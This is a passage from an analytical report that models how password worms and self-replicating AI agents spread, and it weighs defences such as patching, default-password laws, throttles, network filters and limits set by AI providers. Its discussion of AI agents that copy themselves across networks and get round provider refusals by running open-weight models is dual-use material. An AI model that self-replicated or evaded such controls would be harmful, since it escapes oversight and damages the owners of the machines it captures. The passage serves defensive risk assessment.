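At that pace, an infection would last just over two years on average. The true average was probably shorter, because Conficker was still infecting some machines, so infections were being removed faster than the total fell.

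Six countries, including Germany and Japan, had national programmes that helped internet providers warn infected customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the Conficker worm declined faster in those countries. Providers may have ignored Conficker because its operators had lost control of it, so the finding is weak evidence about how they would treat a botnet that was attacking people. Still, two North American providers that did warn customers said that some repeatedly ignored the messages and others were soon reinfected.

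Mozi, which infects routers, video recorders and similar devices through weak passwords and old software flaws, has also survived without an operator. In late 2023, somebody sent infected devices a program that shut the malware down. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, similar to counts from 2019 and 2022.

Each Mozi infection gets a new identifier, so the researchers could measure how long infections lasted. The average was 49 hours and the median about 10. At that average, Mozi would have to infect roughly 6,000 devices a day to keep 12,500 infected. This steady turnover looks like the SIS model at its resting level, with N hardly changed.

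The 49-hour average counts infections that the researchers saw only once as lasting zero hours. Excluding them raises the average to 8.7 days. The true value is probably in between, because some of those infections must have lasted longer than a moment, while others ended quickly.

The next table applies these averages to the two doubling times, which are again assumed to have been measured before any removal. It includes the dropout rate of one to two a day from Herwig and colleagues' study of Hajime.

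| Evidence | Average time infected | R0 if the worm doubles every 75 minutes | R0 if it doubles every three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime | 12–24 hours | 7–13 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Mozi, all infections | 49 hours | 27 | 0.5 |
| Mirai, quarantined customers | about 3 days | 40 | 0.7 |
| Mirai, customers told nothing | about 5.5 days | 73 | 1.3 |
| Mozi, without single sightings | 8.7 days | 116 | 2.0 |
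| Conficker | 2.1 years | 10,000 | 180 |

None of these clean-up rates would stop a worm that doubles every 75 minutes. A worm that takes three days to double would die out in the first three cases, but it would spread easily if it could survive restarts as Conficker did. The Conficker figure comes from PCs, though, and malware has fewer places to install itself permanently on many cheap devices.

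### Fixing machines before a worm arrives

Recent data suggest that organisations are slow to patch even the software flaws that attackers are known to use. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 report had fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. A worm that doubled every three days would spread from one machine to about 20,000 in 43 days if nobody cleaned any of them.

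The equipment that connects company networks to the internet did somewhat better in Verizon's 2025 report. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that organisations had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in this equipment, in a median of 32 days. These figures are a poor guide to how quickly weak passwords are fixed, because patches are announced publicly and often install automatically, while owners usually learn of a weak password only if somebody tests it.

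Japan's NOTICE programme tests devices for weak passwords, and internet providers pass its warnings on to the owners. Eto and Kasama (2025), in *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years*, report that the number of weak Telnet and SSH logins the programme found fell from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023. That is a decline of 32 percent, or about 12 percent a year. At this pace, the number would halve in a little over five years.

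It is hard to tell how much of the decline the warnings caused, because there was no comparison group and some owners would have replaced their devices anyway. December 2020 was also the peak, so measuring from a more typical month would show a smaller fall. But new weak devices kept coming online during those three years, so owners must have fixed or removed more devices than the difference between the two counts.

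One reason for the slow progress is that people overlook or distrust the warnings. Takashima describes a study in which NICT watched people deal with their email in a room furnished like a home. Only 5 percent paid attention to the warning. Fewer than half of the others noticed it, and of those, 89 percent thought it was spam or didn't concern them. In the Mirai trial, half of the emailed customers who were interviewed didn't remember receiving a message.

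Providers also told NICT that owners can't act on a warning if they don't know which device it refers to. They said business customers respond quickly, while private customers are hard to reach. Businesses in the Mirai trial were slow to clean up, but nobody had warned them.

Devices are fixed much faster when one company can act for thousands of owners. Takashima describes a provider for apartment buildings whose wall-mounted routers had management pages open to the internet. After the provider blocked access from outside, NOTICE detected about a tenth as many of these routers. In another case, a manufacturer sent out a software update for its home routers while NOTICE warned their owners, and the average number of infected routers fell from 6,000 to 2,000. The update fixed a software flaw, but blocking outside access also protects routers with weak passwords, because strangers can no longer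 try to log in.

### Laws against default passwords

Laws on default passwords do nothing for an infected machine. They shrink N gradually by changing what manufacturers may sell.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2020. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets the law's password requirement if each unit has a different factory password, or if the owner has to choose a new one before using it. A worm that tries a fixed list of factory logins should then fail on most units.

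Britain passed its law in 2022, and it came into force on 29 April 2024, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*. The law bans universal default passwords and easily guessable ones, according to OPSS's *Regulations*. Without the second ban, a manufacturer could give each device a different password that follows an obvious pattern. Manufacturers must also state how long they will provide security updates. The law firm Cooley reports that fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and that the authorities can recall products.

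The European Union has two sets of rules. Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment, such as Wi-Fi cameras and routers, has had to meet cybersecurity requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, also covers most other products that contain software and requires secure default settings. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws under the Act since 11 September 2026, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027.

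In Japan, models released since the 2019 standard make up less than a tenth of the devices with weak web logins. This is the clearest evidence of an effect, and Takashima presents it as proof that the standard works.

A rough calculation supports Takashima's conclusion. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, about 47 percent of devices in use should be less than six years old. These newer devices would make up less than 10 percent of the weak ones only if they were at most an eighth as likely as older devices to accept a weak login. The true difference is probably smaller, because shops keep selling old models for years after their release.

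Some certified models still accept weak logins, and Japan's communications ministry is now working on a revision of the rules.

All these laws will reduce the number of weak devices slowly, because none of them requires owners to replace the ones they already have. If every new device were secure and owners replaced a tenth of the remaining old ones each year, N would take more than six years to halve. At that rate, Britain's ban would have removed about a quarter of the country's weak devices by December 2026.

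The actual decline may well be slower. In many countries, Conficker infections fell more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it attacked, which suggests people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them. Old equipment can also come back into use. In September 2025, the number of addresses spreading Mozi at one Pakistani provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues think old or discontinued devices may have come online.

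A worm can also reach countries that have no such law. Many of Mirai's infections were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, so a ban in Britain or California has little direct effect on the worldwide N. It could have a larger indirect effect if manufacturers sell the same secure model everywhere. Even if every country had adopted Britain's ban on the day it took effect, a worm that picks addresses at random would have lost only about a quarter of its infection rate by December 2026. That loss would stop the worm only if its R0 had been below about 1.3.

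## How much do rate limits and network filters slow the spread?

Replacing old devices takes years, but a network operator can block a worm's traffic within hours. Blocks and rate limits mostly lower the infection rate β, so they can slow an outbreak even if nobody cleans a machine or changes a password.

### Limits on logins

A login limit restricts how many wrong passwords someone can enter. It lowers β by making a worm less likely to guess the password of a machine it has reached.

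NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the current American rules for people logging in to government systems in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). One chapter, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, allows at most 100 wrong attempts in a row on an account. The system must then disable the password, and the owner must register a new one. The limit is a compromise, since a hundred guesses at a six-digit code succeed one time in 10,000, while a much lower limit would force more people to recover their accounts.

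Another NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, lets each organisation set its own limit on failed logins. When a user reaches the limit, the system can delay the next attempt, lock the account or alert an administrator. Automatic lockouts are usually temporary, because a permanent one would let anyone shut the owner out by entering wrong passwords.

Limits on failed logins do little to protect a device with a known factory password, because the first attempt succeeds. When Cui and Stolfo searched the internet in 2010, they tried one login on each device they recognised, and more than half a million devices accepted it. Mirai made ten guesses per device, also far below NIST's limit. If every device had instead locked the account after three wrong guesses, Mirai's chance of getting in on each visit would have fallen from about one in six to one in 20.

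Survey figures for N, the number of susceptible machines, already partly reflect limits on failed logins, so lowering N to account for those limits would count some of their effect twice. Japan's NOTICE programme, for example, tries several hundred combinations on each device, so its count probably leaves out many devices that lock after a few failures.

Some of NIST's other rules do more, because they take machines out of N altogether. A system has to reject any new password that is on a list of common or leaked ones. The list needs to include only the passwords that an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit. A second factor, such as a one-time code, protects a machine even if the attacker knows the password. The intruder who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 2026 used management pages that required only a password. However, NIST's rules don't bind the makers of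 cheap cameras.

### Limits on outgoing connections

A connection throttle limits how quickly a machine can contact others, which lowers β once the machine is infected. The best-known design, from Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002), limits how quickly a machine can contact new ones. An uninfected computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently, while a fast worm contacts as many new ones as it can, so the limit should hinder the worm without bothering the user.

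*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that lets a computer connect freely to the last five machines it contacted. Connections to any others wait in a queue that releases one per second. Once 100 connections are waiting, the throttle blocks all further ones. It stopped Nimda, a Windows worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, and a test worm that tried 20 addresses a second in 5.4 seconds. A Mirai-infected device that tries six addresses a second would lengthen the queue by five connections a second, so the throttle would stop it in about 20 seconds.

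Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda on a closed network of 16 computers, with the throttle on some of them.

| Computers with a throttle | Spread of Nimda |
|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes |
| 25% or 50% | All 16 infected slightly sooner |
| 75% | About half infected after 20 minutes, and not all after 70 |
| 100% | No spread |

Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, explain why throttling only some machines does little to slow a worm. If a share α of machines have a perfect throttle, the others still spread the worm at full speed, and the average infection rate falls from β to (1 − α)β. Throttling half the machines therefore slows the worm by at most a factor of two, and throttling 90 percent by at most a factor of ten. In the test on 16 computers, throttling half of them slowed the worm even less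 than the formula predicts, but that network is probably too small to test the formula, since one machine without a throttle can search all of it.

For a worm like Mirai, the formula implies that throttles would have to cover 80 to 90 percent of devices to bring the reproduction number R0 down to 1. With half a million susceptible devices, each infected device would infect about ten others a day. If devices drop out once or twice a day, as they did from the Hajime botnet, R0 is between 5 and 10 without throttles. Brumley and colleagues point out that owners have little reason to install a throttle, because it protects other people's machines and not their own. Manufacturers or internet providers could reach that coverage more easily.

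Limiting incoming connections as well would give owners some protection. Jamil and Chen found that limiting both works much better than limiting outgoing connections alone. They adapted a model from human epidemiology in which people live in households, treating each network as a household.

Throttles must also let ordinary traffic through, or people will switch them off. Twycross and Williamson ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulated throttle, which never flagged legitimate traffic as a worm. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several designs on normal and attack traffic from a sizable network. The designs that used DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, made far fewer errors than the rest. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before they connect, while a worm that picks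 addresses at random does not.

A throttle of one new machine per second would not slow an agent that reasons about every target. Each copy of Guan and colleagues' worm made less than one attempt a day, and the throttle allows 86,400 new contacts a day. A limit on the total number of new contacts over several weeks would apply to slow worms too. With half a million susceptible machines on the internet, a worm that searches at random has to try about 8,600 addresses on average to find one. If somebody inspected each device before it had contacted that many, the average infected device would infect fewer than one other, however slowly the worm worked. Few cameras have any reason to contact thousands of different machines, so the limit would rarely interrupt their normal use.

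### How quickly network filters have to act

Network filters can stop a worm's traffic before it reaches a vulnerable machine. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two kinds in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). A blacklist blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. In the model, this has the same effect as removing them, so it raises γ. A content filter blocks any traffic that matches a known pattern in the worm's attack, which cuts β for every copy at once.

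Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten attempts per second from each infected one. They first assumed that every machine used the filter being tested. To keep infections below 1 percent after 24 hours, a blacklist had to include each infected machine within 20 minutes of its infection. A content filter had to start blocking the worm within two hours of the start of the outbreak, because one pattern was enough to block all the copies.

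The 20-minute figure comes from the epidemic model. Brumley and colleagues show that a blacklist has the same deadline as clean-up, 1/β, which is 19.9 minutes for the simulated worm. The same reasoning applies to slower worms, so the table's times for the two slower worms are the simulated times scaled in proportion to the doubling time.

| | Simulated Code Red | Worm that doubles every 75 minutes | Worm that doubles every three days |
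|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 14 minutes | 75 minutes | 3 days |
| Time to blacklist each infected machine | 20 minutes | 1.8 hours | 4.3 days |
| Time to start content filtering | 2 hours | 11 hours | 26 days |

Moore and colleagues considered 24 hours a reasonable minimum for specialists to develop and deploy a treatment for a new worm, and concluded from Code Red that administrators can't routinely respond faster. People would therefore respond too late to the first two worms, and only automatic filters could contain them. People would have several days to respond to the third.

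For an agent, the blacklist times are probably a better guide than the content-filtering times. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering works no better than a blacklist if each copy of a worm needs its own pattern. Guan and colleagues' worm devised a new attack for each target, so a single pattern would be unlikely to match all the attacks. A login with the correct factory password also looks much like a login by the owner.

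A blacklist can block only the infected machines it lists. If it listed a tenth of them, as the daily reports in the Mirai clean-up trial did, R0 would fall by only about 10 percent.

### Who has to filter

In the quarantine simulations, containment also depended on which networks ran the filters. Moore and colleagues placed the machines that Code Red had infected on a July 2001 map of the internet and started content filters after two hours. When three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the largest internet providers worked much better because those providers carry other networks' traffic. Filters at the top 20 providers limited the worm to a minority of the vulnerable machines, and filters at the top 40 kept it below 5 percent.

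Faster worms were harder to stop. If each infected machine made 100 attempts a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, even if they acted within a second, because the worm spread over the few paths they didn't cover. A worm that relies on agents would be far slower, so those gaps would matter less.

During the Code Red outbreak, administrators set up filters by hand. Some blocked all incoming web traffic, which also made their own websites unreachable. Others used routers that could recognise and block the worm's requests while letting ordinary visitors through. These measures protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm.

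### Blocking remote logins

An internet provider can also block a whole service permanently by refusing connections to the port it uses, without having to notice an outbreak first. This lowers β because more of the worm's attempts fail. It also shrinks N if a machine's own provider blocks all outside access to that port.

Blocking Telnet at the ten largest providers on the 2001 map would have covered 88 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines. For a worm like Mirai, that would cut R0 from 5–10 to 0.6–1.2, and blocking it at the top 20 would bring R0 below 1. The map is old, and more traffic may now bypass large providers by passing directly between networks. But the calculation shows that a few companies could do more against a Telnet worm than millions of device owners.

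In 2026, a large provider appeared for a time to have done this. GreyNoise, which monitors internet traffic, saw Telnet traffic fall by 59 percent and stay low, while 18 networks stopped sending any. Its *2026-01-14* (2026) suggests that a company carrying traffic between other networks began blocking Telnet on 14 January, six days before a Telnet flaw was publicly disclosed. GreyNoise acknowledged that it could not prove this explanation.

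Terrace Networks then tested 56 networks that were supposedly affected, and Telnet test traffic got through for 55 of them, according to Particle.news' *New Analysis Disputes Claims of Pre-Disclosure Telnet Blocking*. The fall is therefore poor evidence of blocking. Even if blocking had cut a worm's attempts by 59 percent, it would only have reduced an R0 of 5 to 10 to between 2 and 4.

Better evidence comes from the Japanese provider that blocked outside access to its apartment-building routers. NOTICE then detected about a tenth as many of them as before. A provider can easily block access to equipment it manages, but blocking SSH or web traffic for all customers would be much harder because many of them need those services.

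### Dividing company networks

Segmentation divides a company's network into parts and restricts the connections between them, which shrinks N for a worm that has got into one part. If a company splits 1,000 machines into ten equal segments, a worm that can't leave its first segment infects at most 100 machines. If the barriers leak and each infected segment spreads the worm to an average of 0.5 others, the worm reaches about two segments in total.

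Guan and colleagues recommend segmentation and a new check of the user's identity and rights for every access request, but they did not test either measure.

Their worm might be especially vulnerable to network barriers. Its attacks on credentials often needed a password from another machine, and that password would be useless if the worm could not connect to the machine it was for. Copies on small devices are also designed to rely on captured machines with graphics processors to run the model. A company has little reason to let its cameras connect to such machines, and blocking those connections would leave a copy on a camera without a model. Dividing a network into segments is less useful if an administrator's computer can reach all of them, since a worm that captures that computer can reach them too.

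### Limits set by AI providers

Companies that host AI models can refuse harmful requests, cap each account's use, and close accounts. Refusals and caps lower β for a self-replicating agent and reduce the number of machines a fleet can try. Closing an account raises γ, because it stops every copy that depends on that account.

A cap on an account's model calls can also stop exponential growth, because all copies of the agent share it. Suppose an account allows 10,000 calls a day and an agent needs 300 calls per target. The agents on that account can attack about 33 targets a day in total, whether there are ten agents or 10,000. If 5 percent of the attacks succeed, they take over fewer than two machines a day.

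None of this restricts an agent that runs an open-weight model on captured machines. Guan and colleagues therefore call refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. They are right that even perfect controls at AI companies would not stop a worm of this design, and that an attacker who controls the machine can get around the safeguards built into an open model.

Such a worm is still limited in how often it can call its model, because its copies have to share the few suitable processors it captures. This limit works much like a provider's cap, except that it rises whenever the worm captures another processor.

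An agent that avoids AI companies may also have to use a weaker model. In Palisade Research's tests, the best open model succeeded less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. If that carried over to a real outbreak, switching to the open model would cut β by more than half. Open models have probably improved since then, so the reduction may now be smaller.

The limits matter most for fleets run on commercial models, but they don't always work. The intruder who broke into the FortiGate firewalls used at least two commercial AI services. There are no published figures on how often refusals or account closures have prevented intrusions, so any value for their effect on β would be a guess.

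### Doubling in an hour or in days

The value of slowing a worm by half depends on how soon people respond. The table shows how many machines are infected over time if a worm starts on one machine and 500,000 are susceptible. It assumes that nobody cleans the infected machines.

| Doubling time | After one day | After one week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 270,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
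| 2.5 hours (half the speed) | 780 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 days | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 6 days (half the speed) | 1 | 2 | 30 |

If specialists need a day to respond to the fast worm, halving its speed reduces the number of machines infected by then from 270,000 to fewer than 1,000, but it makes no difference if they need a week. Jamil and Chen describe rate control as a way to gain time for other defences.

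A worm that doubles every three days already gives people weeks to respond, but only if they notice it. After a week it would be on only five machines, which could easily escape attention. Guan and colleagues' worm left consistent traces that monitoring could detect, such as the same logins reused on one machine after another, but they warn that another worm might hide better.

A slow worm also has an R0 closer to 1, the level below which it dies out, so a modest limit may be enough to stop it. If infections were cleaned up at the rate seen among customers who were told nothing in the Mirai trial, a worm that doubles every three days would have an R0 of about 1.3. Filters that blocked a quarter of its attempts would bring that just below 1. The same filters would reduce the R0 of a worm that doubles every 75 minutes from 73 to 55, which is far too little to stop it.

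## What scale of harm do the numbers support?

In the logistic model, a worm that starts on one machine needs about 20 doublings to infect half of a population of a million. Exponential growth would take only 19, but growth slows as targets run out. Twenty doublings take 25 hours at Mirai's published average of 75 minutes each, and 60 days at three days each, an illustrative pace for an agent built on a small model.

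The number of machines that a password-guessing worm could take over, N, has little effect on how long the worm takes to infect half of them, if the doubling time stays the same. N ranges from 100,000 to three million, and infecting half takes 16.6 doublings at the low end and 21.5 at the high end. Uncertainty about N therefore matters much more for how many machines a worm reaches than for how soon it reaches them.

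### Three cases compared

In the table, "measured" values were counted in a real outbreak, survey or experiment, "projected" values were calculated, and "assumed" values were chosen for illustration.

| Case | Conditions | Machines reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password worm | Hajime in early 2018 | 40,000 at once (measured) | Steady for two months (measured) |
| Password worm | Mirai in 2016, factory logins only | 200,000–300,000 at once (measured) | About seven weeks (measured) |
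| Password worm | Doubles every 75 minutes (measured); a million targets, no cleaning (assumed) | 500,000 (projected) | 25 hours (projected) |
| Self-replicating agent | 33 vulnerable laboratory machines | 20 (measured) | 7 days (measured) |
| Self-replicating agent | Doubles every three days before cleaning (assumed); infections last 49 hours (measured) | About 2, then none (projected) | A few days (projected) |
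| Self-replicating agent | Same doubling time, 500,000 targets (assumed); infections last 5.5 days (projected) | 107,000 at rest (projected) | Eight months to reach half of that (projected) |
| Self-replicating agent | Same doubling time, a million targets, no cleaning (assumed) | 500,000 (projected) | 60 days (projected) |
| Agent fleet | 1,000 agents, 20 attempts each a day (assumed); 1 in 1,500 succeeds (measured) | 800 (projected) | 60 days (assumed) |
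| Agent fleet | Same fleet (assumed); 13.8% succeed (measured) | 166,000 (projected) | 60 days (assumed) |

The estimate for the password worm is the most reliable because two real botnets support it. It depends most on N, the number of vulnerable machines. Plausible values of N range from 100,000 to 3 million, which changes the number of infected machines 30-fold, while doubling the worm's speed saves only half a day. At the low end of that range, a worm like Mirai would barely find enough targets to keep spreading.

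How far the self-replicating agent spreads depends mainly on how long each copy survives. If infections last two days on average, the outbreak ends almost at once. At an average of five and a half days, the agent eventually controls about a fifth of its targets, but takes most of a year to do so. Both durations come from studies of real infections, so the evidence does not show whether such an agent would spread on the open internet at all.

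A public simulator from Palisade Research projects much faster spread, with 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is one doubling every 53 minutes, close to the 54 minutes per machine in the group's laboratory chain. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable targets, so it shows how fast an agent could copy itself if it never had to search for them.

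The fleet's result depends most on the share of attempts that succeed, which differs 200-fold between the two rows. Its totals count break-ins, and the operator would hold fewer machines at any one time because some drop out. In the closest real case, an intruder entered more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in five weeks, which is near the lower figure, although people directed that campaign.

### Traffic floods

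Mirai did most of its harm to people who didn't own an infected device. In September 2016, its operators flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second and knocked it offline. On 21 October, they attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that translates website names into network addresses, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, Twitter or PayPal. Antonakakis and colleagues, who recorded more than 15,000 Mirai attacks in five months, think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services and hit Dyn's other customers by accident.

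The largest floods have since grown about 50-fold. In May 2025 the record was 7.3 terabits (7,300 gigabits) per second, according to the *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* from Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks. Later that year the Aisuru botnet, which Cloudflare (2025) estimated at 1 to 4 million machines, reached 29.7 terabits per second in an attack that lasted 69 seconds (The Hacker News' *Record 29.7 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2025)). In the last quarter of 2025, Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf, set a new record of 31.4 terabits per second (PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026)). Microsoft also faced a flood of 15.72 terabits per second in 2025, according to TechRadar's *This DDoS group just smashed the previous record* (2025).

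Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 floods above one terabit per second in the first half of 2026, 805 of them in the second quarter. Cloudflare (2026) counted only 251 in the third quarter. The company suggests that police action against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets may explain the drop, but it dates that action to early 2026, and the number of large floods rose sixfold in the spring. Botnets classed as Mirai variants still sent at least a fifth of the flood traffic that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter.

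These attacks give a rough idea of what a password worm's botnet could do. If all of Mirai's 200,000 to 300,000 devices joined the attack on Krebs, each sent 2 to 3 megabits per second. The same calculation gives 7 to 30 megabits per second for each Aisuru device. At these rates, half a million devices, the most likely value of N, could send between 1 and 15 terabits per second, enough to strain major internet infrastructure but well short of the record.

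An attacker needs far fewer devices to do serious damage. Cloudflare estimates that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and that a thousandth of that can overwhelm a single website. At the rates above, an attack on the data centre would require between 3,000 and 50,000 devices, and one on the website at most 50. Harm doesn't rise in proportion to the size of the botnet, because a worm that captured 50,000 cameras could already take almost any unprotected target offline. Capturing ten times as many would mainly help against well-protected targets.

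A flood may cost a well-protected company nothing, but even one lasting less than a minute can cause failures that take an unprotected company hours or days to repair, and it can lose business for that whole time. No reliable worldwide total exists for these losses, so any dollar figure for a password worm's floods would be a guess.

### Selling victims' connections

Botnet operators also sell the use of their victims' internet connections. GreedyRat, the botnet of Android TV boxes, may earn about $70,000 a month this way, according to ThreatRoundup. It installs six to eight bandwidth-sharing programs on each box, and its operators also rent out the boxes as imitation phones for fraud. A password worm that captured similar devices could presumably sell the use of their connections too.

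The revenue comes to 11 to 16 cents per box per month, depending on whether it is divided by the 660,000 boxes whose identifiers researchers collected or the 450,000 active on one of the operators' accounts. At that rate, half a million machines would bring in $50,000 to $80,000 a month. American connections sell for the most, so the income would depend heavily on where the machines were.

An operator who spent $5 on agents to capture each machine, the invented price from the round-number example, would need about three to four years to recover the money by selling connections. Few infections on cheap devices last that long. A fixed program can profit from these devices because it captures them for almost nothing, but an operator who pays for agents probably needs more valuable machines.

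The operators' earnings don't measure the victims' losses. The owner of a box may notice a slower connection, or find that websites have blocked the household's address. Krebs reports that strangers' traffic through such boxes is often tied to advertising fraud and the takeover of other people's accounts. Losses from these crimes could be much larger than the price of the connection, but nobody has published an estimate of them per infected device.

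### WannaCry and NotPetya

The largest damage estimates for worms come from two attacks that spread through Windows computers in 2017. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency. It gave an attacker complete control of a machine over the network, without a login. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

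WannaCry appeared on 12 May and encrypted files on about 230,000 machines before a researcher found its kill switch. Halstead and Righetti put its doubling time at about 1.2 hours, almost the same as Mirai's published figure. At that rate, it would have doubled fewer than six times in the seven hours before the researcher found the kill switch, growing 57-fold. It must have started on thousands of machines or spread much faster at first, so its doubling time, like Mirai's, does not describe growth from a single machine.

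NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian attackers put it into an update for accounting software that most Ukrainian companies used, and it destroyed data while displaying a fake ransom demand. It spread only within connected company networks, some of which extended abroad. The estimate of about 664,000 infections is weak because it comes from one anonymous expert's figure for Ukraine.

To estimate NotPetya's cost, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on work by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared those companies' customers with similar unaffected businesses and found that the customers had lost a further $7.3 billion in revenue. Some of that revenue probably went to competitors, so the total overcounts the loss to society, but it also omits losses to governments and Ukrainian companies. A cruder method,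 scaling up a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national loss, gives only $2.6 billion.

Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion in damage for NotPetya, or roughly $15,000 per infected machine. For WannaCry, they suggest $1 billion to $4 billion. They got the upper figure by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, and the lower one by extrapolating from losses in English hospitals. They have little confidence in either.

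They also ask what would have happened if WannaCry had had no kill switch, or if NotPetya had targeted every country.

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for 2 to 13 more hours, no machines patched | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The world loses the same share of output as Ukraine did | $408 billion |
| The world loses the same share of computers as Ukraine did | $25 billion |
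| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's for a ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the first row is too high at the upper end, because growth would have slowed and people would have disconnected their machines. The third row gives $25 billion for 100 million destroyed computers at $500 each, but the correct total is $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti give most weight to the Lloyd's scenarios and conclude that worse versions could have caused about $100 billion in damage. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, since computers are better protected than in 2017.

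### The survey of experts and forecasters

The main purpose of Halstead and Righetti's report is to estimate how much AI could add to this risk. They multiply the chance that each class of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states, is able to launch a data-damaging worm in a given year by the chance that somebody in that class is willing to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack is

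1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅).

The expected annual loss is the probability of an attack in a given year multiplied by the damage it would cause. For example, a 20 percent chance each year of a worm that causes $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion a year.

In a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave their own estimates. They considered a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. In the default version of the scenario, anyone could download the AI model, and it had no safeguards.

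The sample was very small. Of 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first round in mid-2025, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts took part in the second round that winter. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents did not discuss their answers with one another.

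| Median estimate of total damage from data-damaging worms in 2026 | Without further AI progress | In the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The median probability that respondents gave to at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which counts only the first major attack, gives an increase in damage of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

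The dollar amounts in the table are probably too high. Two data-damaging worms have cost more than $1 billion each since 2009, and together they average on the order of $1 billion a year. The respondents' starting point was at least ten times that, which Halstead and Righetti call implausible. The three- to fivefold increase may be more reliable than the amounts, although it comes from the same few people.

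Most respondents thought that safeguards, or giving defenders a four-month head start with the model, would reduce the risk. They disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

### Are powerful exploits the bottleneck?

Halstead and Righetti argue that developing an elite exploit is much harder than everything else needed for a data-damaging worm. Their best evidence is the timing of the attacks. Lone hackers released many large worms before 2005, when computers were easier to break into. Since 2009, the only major ones have been WannaCry and NotPetya, both released within three months of the leak of the NSA's exploits. Prices also support their argument, since a ransomware program sells for about $1,000, while brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit.

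The leak is also evidence that building a destructive worm takes more than an exploit. Anybody could download EternalBlue for several weeks while many machines remained unpatched, yet the destructive worms came from two states. Halstead and Righetti estimate that even with an elite exploit, a lone professional hacker would have only a 1 to 20 percent chance of being able to build such a worm within a year. But a model that could write the exploit might well help with the rest of the work, in which case both obstacles would be overcome together.

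Developing exploits is probably less of a bottleneck now than it was at the time of the survey. In a test on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181. The median respondents had expected AI to reach the scenario's level of capability in about 2030 or later, and Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast too cautious.

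They also accept that a worm might do comparable damage without an elite exploit, for instance by combining weaker exploits or changing its own code as it spreads. They leave the study of such worms to other researchers, so their report does not show that an adaptive agent needs an elite exploit.

### When the billions apply to weak passwords

Most of the half a million devices with weak passwords are cameras, recorders and home routers. They hold little data that anyone would pay to recover, and few businesses stop work when one fails. Applying NotPetya's $15,000 per machine to all these devices, which gives $7.5 billion, is therefore misleading. If a worm destroyed all 500,000 and each cost an assumed $100 to replace, the bill would be $50 million.

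Halstead and Righetti also exclude worms that build botnets, which is what most password worms have done. They consider these worms less dangerous than ones that destroy data, because the harm from flooding a target with traffic depends so much on the target. Four fifths of the NotPetya loss that Crosignani and colleagues measured fell on the customers of eight companies. The size of the loss depended less on how many machines were infected than on which businesses had to stop.

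This reply fails when a weak or shared password opens a company's network. NotPetya is the clearest example. It spread partly through an exploit that Microsoft had patched, but it also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched machines. It infected about 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, and recovered only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one backup server offline.

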